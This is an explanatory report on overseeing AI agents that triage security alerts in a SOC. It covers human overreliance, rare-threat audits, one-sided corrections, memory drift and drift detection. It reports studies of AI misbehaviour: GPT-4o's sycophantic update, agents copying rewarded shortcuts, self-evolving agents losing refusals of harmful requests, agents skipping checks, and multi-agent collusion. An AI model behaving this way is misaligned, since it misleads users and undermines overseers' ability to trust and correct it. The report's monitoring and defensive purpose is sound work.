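These results support hiding the agent's verdict when a person checks an alert, but not removing people from triage altogether, since a radiologist still read every scan. Having analysts judge every closed email without seeing the verdict would take 392 hours in the example month, so a SOC should reserve these checks for random audits and for alerts where a miss would be especially harmful.

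### Evidence that people can confirm quickly

When analysts do see an agent's reasoning, its form matters. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. A long, persuasive explanation doesn't make checking that easy, but a screenshot or a link to the log entry behind a claim might. Screenshots made analysts at a university SOC more willing to use their agent's reports.

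People can still miss the same errors when they have better evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

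The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a written summary linked claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price or search the wrong dates in the right log.

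For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record of steps. Clicking a requirement or assumption took participants to the relevant text and screenshot. Half of the answers they checked were wrong:

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
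| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, participants recognised errors faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They were also more confident when they missed an error with the new display.

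The green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A triage report with a tick beside "sender verified" could mislead analysts in the same way. It would be safer to show the sender's address and the lookup result, and let the analyst decide whether the sender is verified. The report should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find, which several participants asked for.

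People may also have good reasons for a quick check. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before starting work. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line. That division of effort is sensible if the later inspection takes place, but nobody inspects an auto-closed alert later unless the SOC arranges it.

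Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lets developers question a plan's assumptions and comment on particular parts. The 16 developers who tested it felt more in control and focused more on what the software should do, but they took longer. A SOC should expect similar delays, and could limit detailed review to decisions with serious consequences.

### Looking for threats that are almost never there

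People who audit closed alerts are also subject to the rare-target effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this effect in X-ray baggage searches. When 2% of bags contain a threat, rather than 50%, people detect a smaller share of the threats and decide more quickly that a bag is safe.

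*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the proportion. When 90% were cancerous, they wrongly called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. Both errors could occur in one SOC. Almost all closed emails are harmless, so analysts may miss the few threats among them. Most escalated emails are real threats, so analysts may confirm the agent's false alarms.

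Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each has a probability p of recognising a threat, and they judge independently, the probability that at least two out of three recognise it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did alone. A SOC therefore shouldn't let a majority vote clear a suspicious email. If any auditor suspects an attack, somebody should investigate further, though this will mean more false alarms.

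Rotating reviewers has a similar limitation. A fresh analyst may be more alert than one who has read harmless emails all afternoon, and rotation keeps more people in practice. But every analyst on the rota sees the same low rate of threats, so they may all become less likely to recognise one. These experiments didn't test rotation, so the case for it is mostly practical.

Airports test security officers with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag and afterwards identifies it as a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats seem more common and gives officers feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. The tests also measure officers' performance.

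*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% when the researchers added one planted target for every three real searches. False alarms did not increase significantly.

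The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were of one letter, students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, but didn't examine more letters before giving up, which may explain the result. A SOC that plants only fake invoices may therefore make its analysts better at spotting fake invoices but not other attacks. It should vary the kinds of attack it plants and include some that its agent has missed before.

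At the ratio in Becker and colleagues' experiment, auditing 300 closed emails would require planting another 100, which would add about four hours of reading. Results from letter searches also may not apply well to emails. But simpler remedies have done worse. In experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, making people wait before answering, or showing them which areas they hadn't looked at, failed to remove the effect.

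Practice cases can also increase false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labelling app, where a third of the images came with feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images without feedback. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the images with feedback from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

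Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped once the researchers averaged the answers of nine people. Majority votes missed 28% of the cancers. Averaged probabilities, corrected for people's known tendency to underestimate, missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Few SOCs have enough staff for nine people to read each email, but even one auditor's "20% likely to be an attack" is more useful than "harmless", because the team can use it to decide which emails to check again.

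### What practitioners fear and propose

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. The interviewees rated overreliance as the most serious of five risks. Their main fear was a missed attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers had chosen the five risks, so the interviews don't show that overreliance would have topped a list written by the interviewees.

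A SOC manager described how an agent could gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. People see that the model works well, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure and fatigue, among other things, and said people feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system.

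Most wanted the model to lean towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This makes sense if people have time to investigate the extra alerts, but too many will tire them and make them careless. Some suggested that two people should approve important decisions. But if both see the agent's verdict first, both may defer to it, so the second approval adds most when each person judges separately.

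Others proposed having a second model look for the first one's mistakes, training staff to recognise overreliance, and requiring models to give reasons and sources. Two practitioners doubted that reasons and sources would be enough, because cited sources can be unreliable and a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. One engineer thought overreliance would stop mattering if models never made errors. That may be true of a perfect model, but the errors of a nearly perfect one are harder for people to spot because they are rare.

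The practitioners often recommended safeguards that they didn't use. For example, almost all mentioned letting the model look up the organisation's own documents, but only one reported doing so. These safeguards are what experienced people believe would help, but Thurner and colleagues didn't test whether any of them work.

### Matching the check to the action

The table below suggests checks for common actions. The checks are stricter where people can't reverse the harm, and the agent may close alerts on its own only if audits and planted threats have shown that it handles that type of alert well. If the SOC has no time for those audits, it should not let the agent close alerts.

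| What the agent does | Can people undo it? | Check beforehand | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence and adds notes | Yes | None | Compare notes with the original evidence during audits |
| Escalates an alert | Yes | None | An analyst investigates, sometimes with the verdict hidden |
| Closes a common, well-tested type of alert | They can reopen the alert, but the attack may have continued | A second model; a person reads whatever it flags | Random audits with verdicts hidden, including planted threats |
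| Closes a new type of alert, or one about payments or administrators' accounts | They can reopen the alert, but the attack may have continued | A person judges it before seeing the verdict; someone else settles disagreements | Random audits |
| Quarantines an email or locks an ordinary user's account | Yes, usually within a day | A second model | A person reviews it the same day |
| Isolates a critical server or blocks a partner's domain | Yes, but not the lost business | A person approves it after checking the original evidence | The system's owner reviews the effect |
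| Deletes data permanently | No | Two people judge it separately, and both must agree | Confirm that only the intended data is gone |

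## How an agent that keeps adapting goes wrong

A SOC chooses its checks using error rates it measured in the past. An agent that keeps learning can get worse between measurements, even if nobody attacks it and every correction it receives is true. Sometimes the alerts change, as when new software made REFINE's credential-theft skill less accurate. The agent's own learning can also make it worse. People may correct only one kind of mistake, stored guidance may pile up and interfere with itself, ratings may reward answers that people like, and experience may make the agent less cautious.

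### Corrections that all point one way

Version A was the better of the two agents in the example month. Analysts reviewed the 240 emails it escalated and found 50 harmless ones, so they could write 50 corrections, all of them reasons to close similar emails. They couldn't write corrections for the ten threats it had closed, because nobody opened those emails.

This does harm mainly when a lesson covers emails it shouldn't, and some lessons will be too broad. Analysts see the false alarms that result but not the missed threats. Their ordinary corrections therefore remove lessons that make the agent flag safe emails, but not those that make it dismiss real threats.

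Some invented rates show where this could lead. Suppose analysts write one lesson for each false alarm, and each month's lessons remove a fifth of the false alarms that remain. Suppose also that every ten lessons lead the agent to close one more real threat a month. If employees keep reporting the same mix of emails, the monthly figures change like this:

| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
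|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| Threats caught (of 200) | 190 | 172 | 167 |
| Missed threats | 10 | 28 | 33 |
| Override rate | 20.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Recall | 95% | 86% | 83.5% |

After a year the agent misses more than three times as many threats, yet the override rate and precision have both improved greatly, and analysts have 70 fewer emails a month to review. Narrower lessons would do less damage, but even if no lesson ever led the agent to close a real threat, it would still miss the original ten each month, because no correction concerns them. The damage in the table slows as analysts run out of false alarms to correct, but in a working SOC, new senders and software would keep producing more false alarms.

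Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, after Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting* (2000). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a worker at a packing plant who has to learn to recognise rotten apples by their appearance. The worker decides whether to taste each apple, and only tasting reveals whether it is good. A worker who wrongly decides that apples with a brown ring are sound will stop tasting them and never discover the mistake. In triage, escalating an email is the equivalent of tasting an apple. Selective labels, which prevent a team from measuring recall, also prevent the agent from learning about its misses.

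*Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the formal version. In each round the learner sees an item and predicts 0 or 1, and it finds out the true answer only if it predicted 1. If M(n) is the number of mistakes it makes in n rounds, it has learned successfully when

M(n) / n → 0 as n grows

which means that its error rate eventually becomes negligible. Theorists are still working out when this is possible. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), for example, studies learners that can choose which item to judge next.

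The standard remedy is to check some items that look fine. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this with an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that randomly picks items the learner would otherwise skip. It runs the algorithm separately for each kind of decision, and checks more often when some kinds are much more common than others. A SOC could similarly set a separate audit rate for each type of alert, so that the most common type doesn't use up the whole sample.

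Insurers have the same difficulty, because they discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that learning from only those claims can be inconsistent, meaning the estimates may stay wrong however much data the insurer collects. It proposes investigating the most suspicious claims most often, but giving even the least suspicious some chance of selection. In triage, a random audit of closed alerts gives even the least suspicious alerts some chance of review.

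### Exclusions that nobody removes

The year of drift in the table was derived, not observed in a deployed agent. The closest field evidence comes from detection rules that people write by hand. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances.

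Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the rules whose exclusions had changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Their explanation is that a noisy rule gives somebody a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody has the job of removing it later. Removing an exclusion also takes more knowledge than adding one, because the maintainer has to find out why it is there and whether the reason still holds.

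In one example, a rule triggered an alert when somebody deleted important scheduled tasks in Windows. Microsoft's Defender software deletes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade set off an alert. The maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts, which Windows uses for its own work. This stopped the false alarms, but it also hid deletions by an attacker who had taken over such an account. The rule contains no guidance on when to reconsider the exclusion.

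Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first. An attacker with no special privileges could also exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right filename.

This is good evidence that exclusions accumulate when people tune rules in response to false alarms. It doesn't show how many attacks the rules missed as a result, and a long-lived exclusion may be sound. In a hand-checked sample, about one in six of the changes that the automatic method flagged as exclusions weren't exclusions of this kind. An agent could accumulate exclusions faster than human maintainers do, because a busy analyst can teach it a new one with a single sentence.

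Other pressures lead maintainers to widen a rule's coverage. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) examines 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and a similar collection run by the software company Splunk. About a quarter to a third of the rules alternated between covering more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. The two findings are compatible, because a maintainer can add a newly reported attack method to a rule without changing its old exclusions.

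Analysts also learn about missed threats from outside the queue. In *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), several described searching old records for newly published signs of an attack. Sometimes a second tool caught what the first had missed. False alarms were still a common reason for adjusting tools, and one analyst judged a tool by the cost of the staff time spent on its false alarms, a measure that would give a perfect score to a tool that never raised an alert.

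Incident reviews and random audits supply the missing corrections, but slowly. If the team audits 300 emails a month from those version A closes, it will find about one missed threat every three months, while analysts will correct about 150 false alarms in the same period. The team should therefore investigate each miss rather than just add it to the other corrections. It should find out which lesson, if any, led the agent to close the email, and search for other emails the agent closed because of that lesson.

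A reviewer can easily see the imbalance by counting the lessons in the agent's memory that favor closing alerts and those that favor escalating them. A high ratio of closing to escalating lessons shows that the agent has had little chance to learn from its misses. It doesn't prove that the agent has become worse, since most reported emails really are harmless. Another warning sign is a fall in confirmed threats while employees report as many emails as before.

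### Guidance that piles up

An agent can get worse as its set of corrections grows, even if the set is balanced. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that repeatedly revises an agent's memory system. The software tests the system on questions about past conversations, diagnoses the wrong answers, and changes something that all questions share, such as the search settings or the instructions for answering. It keeps the change if the score goes up. These systems typically improve for a few rounds and then level off.

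Fang and colleagues recorded which individual questions each change fixed and which it broke. The table shows results on one of their three sets of questions, as percentages of all questions. The last column gives the changes that occurred when they simply tested the same version twice:

| System | Fixed per revision, early → late | Broken per revision, early → late | Fixed / broken with no revision |
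|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 5.0 → 2.9 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| AutoResearchClaw (original version) | 8.7 → 1.2 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| MemPro | 6.7 → 4.7 | 6.1 → 5.6 | 6.0 / 6.1 |
| GEPA | 6.6 → 6.3 | 6.0 → 7.0 | 5.5 / 6.7 |

Late revisions broke at least as many answers as they fixed in 16 of the 18 combinations of system and question set. Many recorded fixes were also illusory. When Fang and colleagues tested each version of MemPro three times, only 4 of 98 late fixes changed an answer from wrong in every test to right in every test. Across the systems, at least half of the accepted improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

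Revisions based on a better diagnosis were more likely to raise the score, but they still broke answers that had been right. In EvolveMem and the original AutoResearchClaw, 17 of the 28 revisions aimed at the main source of errors raised the score, compared with 1 of the 42 aimed elsewhere. Both kinds broke about 4% to 6% of the previously correct answers. Across three systems, 427 of the 499 broken answers were to questions for which the revision had changed the retrieved material. The same thing can happen in a triage agent if a new lesson pushes an older one out of the search results.

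Fang and colleagues express the effect of a revision in a formula. Leaving out chance, it is

change in accuracy ≈ (1 − p) × f − p × h

where p is the share of answers that were right before the revision, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and h is the share of right answers it breaks. (They split f into two factors.) The better revisions fixed roughly 40% of the wrong answers. If they also broke 5% of the right ones, they would help only while

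(1 − p) × 0.40 > p × 0.05

or while accuracy was below about 89%. An agent that was already right 97% of the time would lose more than three and a half percentage points from the same revision. A good agent has few errors left to fix and many correct verdicts to spoil, so a change that would have helped in its first week may do harm a year later.

This applies best to standing instructions and skills, which affect many alerts at once. A lesson about one sender should make far fewer correct verdicts wrong. The experiments also used questions about conversations rather than security alerts, and the revisions still helped overall. MemPro, for example, ended three to six points above its starting accuracy on one set of questions.

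Fang and colleagues then changed MemPro to test each version twice, narrow any revision that broke answers, and keep a revision only if it reliably fixed more answers than it reliably broke. The modified version reached 92.3% accuracy on the questions it practised on, compared with 86.7% for the original. On new questions, the two versions improved by about the same amount, 3.5 and 3.8 points. The clearest benefit was that the modified version's results varied much less from run to run.

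### Rewriting and forgetting

An agent can get worse more suddenly when its whole memory is rewritten. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a language model rewrote an agent's accumulated notes after each step of a test involving everyday apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

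This is a single case, but the loss was abrupt enough that a team could easily spot it by tracking the length of the notes. The loss from a less drastic summary would be harder to notice. If the summary dropped only the mention of the contract from the benefits lesson, the agent's verdicts would stay right until the contract ended.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, prevents collapse by storing guidance as separate numbered items, with a count of how often each has helped or misled the agent. A language model proposes new items, but an ordinary program adds them, so no single step rewrites all the guidance. The items can still be wrong, as shown by the threats ACE missed in the comparison with REFINE.

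An agent can also keep following guidance after the conditions that made it right have changed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and finds more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. The survey warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search more strongly. An agent can likewise keep using a procedure it learned from one success in situations the procedure no longer fits.

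One proposed answer is to let memories fade. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, outline a framework, which they haven't tested experimentally, that removes or archives memories when their weight falls too low. They take the weight from earlier work:

weight = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, η sets how quickly memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve.

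For triage, this could remove the wrong lessons. Suppose η is 90 days and κ is 1. If the agent uses the benefits lesson once a week, the lesson's weight never drops below 0.93, even after the contract ends and the lesson becomes false. The weight of a correct warning about a scam that appears once a year would fall to 0.02 before the agent needed it again. Frequent use is weak evidence that a lesson is still true, so an expiry date tied to the contract would work better.

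Teams can watch for signs that accumulated lessons are causing problems: analysts have to repeat a correction, the agent gives different verdicts on similar emails, or a series of new lessons brings no improvement on the reference set. None of these signs shows which lesson is at fault.

### Learning what people approve of

An agent can also get better at winning approval without getting better at its job. The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

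OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also aimed to make better use of memory and more recent data.

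Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen users' stored memories increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

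The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hasn't published how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the problem. But it shows that a user trial can't reveal this kind of fault if it measures the same user approval the model was trained on.

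Like ChatGPT's users, analysts may prefer some answers for reasons other than accuracy. At the university SOC, for example, analysts often deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty. An agent that treated such edits as feedback could learn to omit such statements.

How much a user's unexamined approval affects an agent depends on how the agent uses it. Datadog's monitoring agent stores a memory after any positive rating, so a thumbs-up given without checking influences it more than it does Microsoft's email agent, which needs a written reason.

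### Copying what worked before

An agent can learn to please people from its memory, without any change to its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had worked well before, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same response to a patient who had been shot.

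Seven models gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time on average when they had the histories, and never without them. The average fell to 51.4% when Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, so a generally capable model isn't necessarily less likely to copy a bad shortcut.

The researchers wrote these histories to make the shortcut tempting, so the 71.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents develop such habits in use. In a second experiment, they let the history grow by itself. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds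 earn good ratings.

The experiment used only ten test requests and simulated customers, so the timing means little. But it shows that one mistake can be enough to change how an agent behaves if the mistake gets positive feedback. A monthly average could hide such a change for weeks. In a SOC, for example, an agent might close a suspicious email from a senior manager's account, get a thumbs-up from an analyst in a hurry, and then become more lenient with every email from senior managers.

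The warning sign is rising approval without better audit results. OpenAI's experience also suggests listening to experienced staff who say an agent's reports have started to feel wrong, even if they can't yet explain why.

### Losing caution through ordinary work

Shao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary experience weakens an agent's refusal to do harmful things. They gave SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of software repairs and let it distil strategies from them. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its input. In a separate experiment, they used a system called AFlow to redesign the steps by which an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. They also tried adding a short warning to each improved agent:

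| | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow agent: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow agent: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SE-Agent's weights stayed the same, and its experience came from ordinary software repairs. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on past experience without checking whether it applied. They warned it to use memories only for reference, which restored less than a third of the lost refusals.

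The AFlow result came from how the redesigned process chose its answers. It made three attempts at each problem and tended to pick the more detailed one, which is sensible for ordinary programming but selects the more harmful program when the request is malicious. Nothing in the design looked dangerous, so a person who reviewed it would probably have approved it.

Training an agent on its own experience had similar effects. One agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites at first, but stopped after training itself on tasks it had generated. Extra safety training for a different self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

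In a SOC, it matters more if a triage agent loses the habit of checking evidence before reaching a verdict than if it stops refusing to write malicious software, because such refusals aren't part of its job. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They gave models mathematics problems and let them choose whether to use a coding tool. Models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They earned 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem and 5 for a correct answer to a hard one.

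On easy problems the models usually succeeded without the tool, so skipping it was sensible. On a hard problem the extra cost of 0.5 points was worth paying whenever the tool raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The researchers tested four models on hard problems, first with no history and then after up to five easy problems, whose results stayed in the model's input. Two of the models had received extra training to use the tool, one from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO) and one from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO):

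| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before → after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Just five easy successes cut tool use by at least half in the two specially trained models, and both ended up less accurate than the model without the extra training. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 157 problems, so the falls in accuracy of four to seven points could be due to chance, though the falls of 13 and 14 points probably aren't.

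An agent that triages reported emails has much the same experience, because most of them are easy and harmless. If it remembers closing dozens of newsletters without opening a link, it may stop opening links, including the one that leads to a fake sign-in page. People become complacent for a similar reason. Unlike most of the other problems, this one shows up in the agent's logs before it causes a missed threat. A team can count how often the agent looks up a sender or opens a link before closing an email.

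Han and colleagues also tested groups of agents, with less uniform results. Eight agents built on Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. When four had to join, training against collusion reduced the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose when it was easy to achieve. When six or eight agents had to join, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost zero. In a bargaining game, a model trained with DPO to keep to its assigned role continued to do so over six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini strayed more often.

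Given these exceptions, Han and colleagues' results fit the conclusion that agents drift when bad behaviour visibly succeeds and tend not to when it fails. This is narrower than their description of alignment, meaning the behaviour that training is supposed to instil, as generally fragile once agents learn from experience. In a SOC, skipping a check succeeds almost every time because almost every email is harmless.

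### From test environments to working agents

Most of this evidence comes from environments that researchers built to produce the problem. They set the rewards, wrote some of the memories, and let the agents run without anyone reviewing what they stored. They also used models that developers have since replaced. The experiments show that these kinds of drift can happen, and some show how, but their percentages don't apply to a supervised triage agent.

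An agent that stores only lessons a person has approved should be less exposed to copied shortcuts than one that writes its own memories after every case. Approval helps much less with one-sided correction, because every approved lesson may be true while the missing ones concern emails that nobody saw. It also does not prevent interference, which a reviewer cannot detect from any single lesson. The evidence from outside the laboratory is also somewhat better for these two problems, at least for hand-written rules.

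Some published figures for drift are weaker still because they come from simulations rather than measurements. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows to model how systems based on GPT-4 and two Claude models might behave over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. In the simulation, drifting agents had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath also generated the correct answers from the simulation.

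The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classified agents as drifting if they scored below 0.70 on a stability index that includes how often people have to intervene, and then found that the drifting agents needed about three times as many interventions as the stable ones. The differences are statistically significant, but in a simulation, significance mainly reflects the assumptions and the number of runs. Rath describes the results as projections, and a SOC can't use them to predict how soon its own agent will start to drift.

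## Detecting drift and undoing changes

A SOC can't predict from published figures how soon its agent will drift, so it has to measure drift itself, using both the reference set and fresh audit samples. The cases and answers in the reference set stay the same, so a different result means the agent has changed. An audit sample contains this week's alerts, so it shows whether the agent still suits its current work.

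| Reference set | Fresh audit | Most likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | Nothing important has changed | Carry on |
| Worse | Worse | The agent has changed | Look for a new lesson, skill or model and reverse it |
| As before | Worse | The world or the standard has changed | Retire old lessons, write new ones and add recent cases to the reference set |
| Worse | As before | The agent has lost ground on cases that are rare at present, or some reference answers are out of date | Read the cases whose verdicts changed |

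When the firm in the benefits example changes provider, the agent still passes the reference set, because the set includes the old enrolment notice with the answer "harmless". Only the audit can reveal the problem. Going back to last month's version wouldn't help, since that version contains the same lesson.

REFINE's credential-theft skill had similar trouble when the company installed new software. Chen and colleagues traced 95.2% of its later false alarms to unfamiliar programs, and calculated that correcting only those false alarms would raise accuracy from 53.7% to 98.0%. A team that knew this could add guidance on the new software and leave the rest of the skill unchanged.

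A team should not ignore a worse reference result, even if the audit looks fine. A good reference set contains many more threats than an audit sample, so it can show that the agent no longer recognises an attack that hasn't arrived this month. The team should also compare results case by case, because the total can stay the same when five verdicts improve and five get worse.

### When the model changes and the lessons don't

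A supplier can replace the underlying model while every stored lesson stays the same, word for word. Chen and colleagues' results show how much the model can matter. They ran an agent with no skill on the same 100 alerts of each type, using two models from different companies:

| Type of alert | Accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 → Kimi-K2.6 | Recall, DeepSeek-V3.2 → Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.550 → 0.730 | 0.987 → 1.000 |
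| Suspicious programs | 0.660 → 0.790 | 0.813 → 0.900 |
| Credential theft | 0.217 → 0.220 | 0.920 → 0.708 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0.917 → 0.930 | 0.890 → 0.670 |

Kimi was more accurate on all four types but missed more threats on two of them. Those two sets contained only eight and nine threats, so the size of the difference is uncertain even after averaging three runs. The experiment also compared rival models, not successive versions of one model, and Chen and colleagues didn't test a skill written for one model on the other. It therefore can't show how well lessons still work after a model is updated.

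A team can test whether the lessons still work with a new model by running the reference set on the old and new models, with and without the lessons. If the new model does worse than the old one only when it has the lessons, it is probably interpreting them differently, and the team should reword them. If it does worse either way, rewording the lessons is unlikely to be enough.

This test requires access to the old model, which a customer may lose when the supplier updates a hosted agent. Microsoft's documented controls for its triage agent, for example, don't include a choice of model version. A customer should therefore rerun the reference set regularly and save every verdict, so that it can compare verdicts from before and after an unannounced update.

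### A four-week alarm

A team can rerun its reference set overnight, but an audit takes weeks to show a change because missed threats are rare. Suppose the team audits 300 auto-closed emails a week and acts if it confirms four or more missed threats in four weeks. Versions A and B from the worked month can stand for a healthy agent and a drifted one, if we treat the month as four weeks. The expected number of misses among the 1,200 audited emails is

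healthy: 1,200 × 10 / 9,760 ≈ 1.2

drifted: 1,200 × 40 / 9,800 ≈ 4.9

The actual number varies by chance, and for rare events like these it roughly follows the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, then

P(four or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

This gives about 4% for the healthy agent and 72% for the drifted one. The team can change the odds by reading more emails or by acting on fewer misses:

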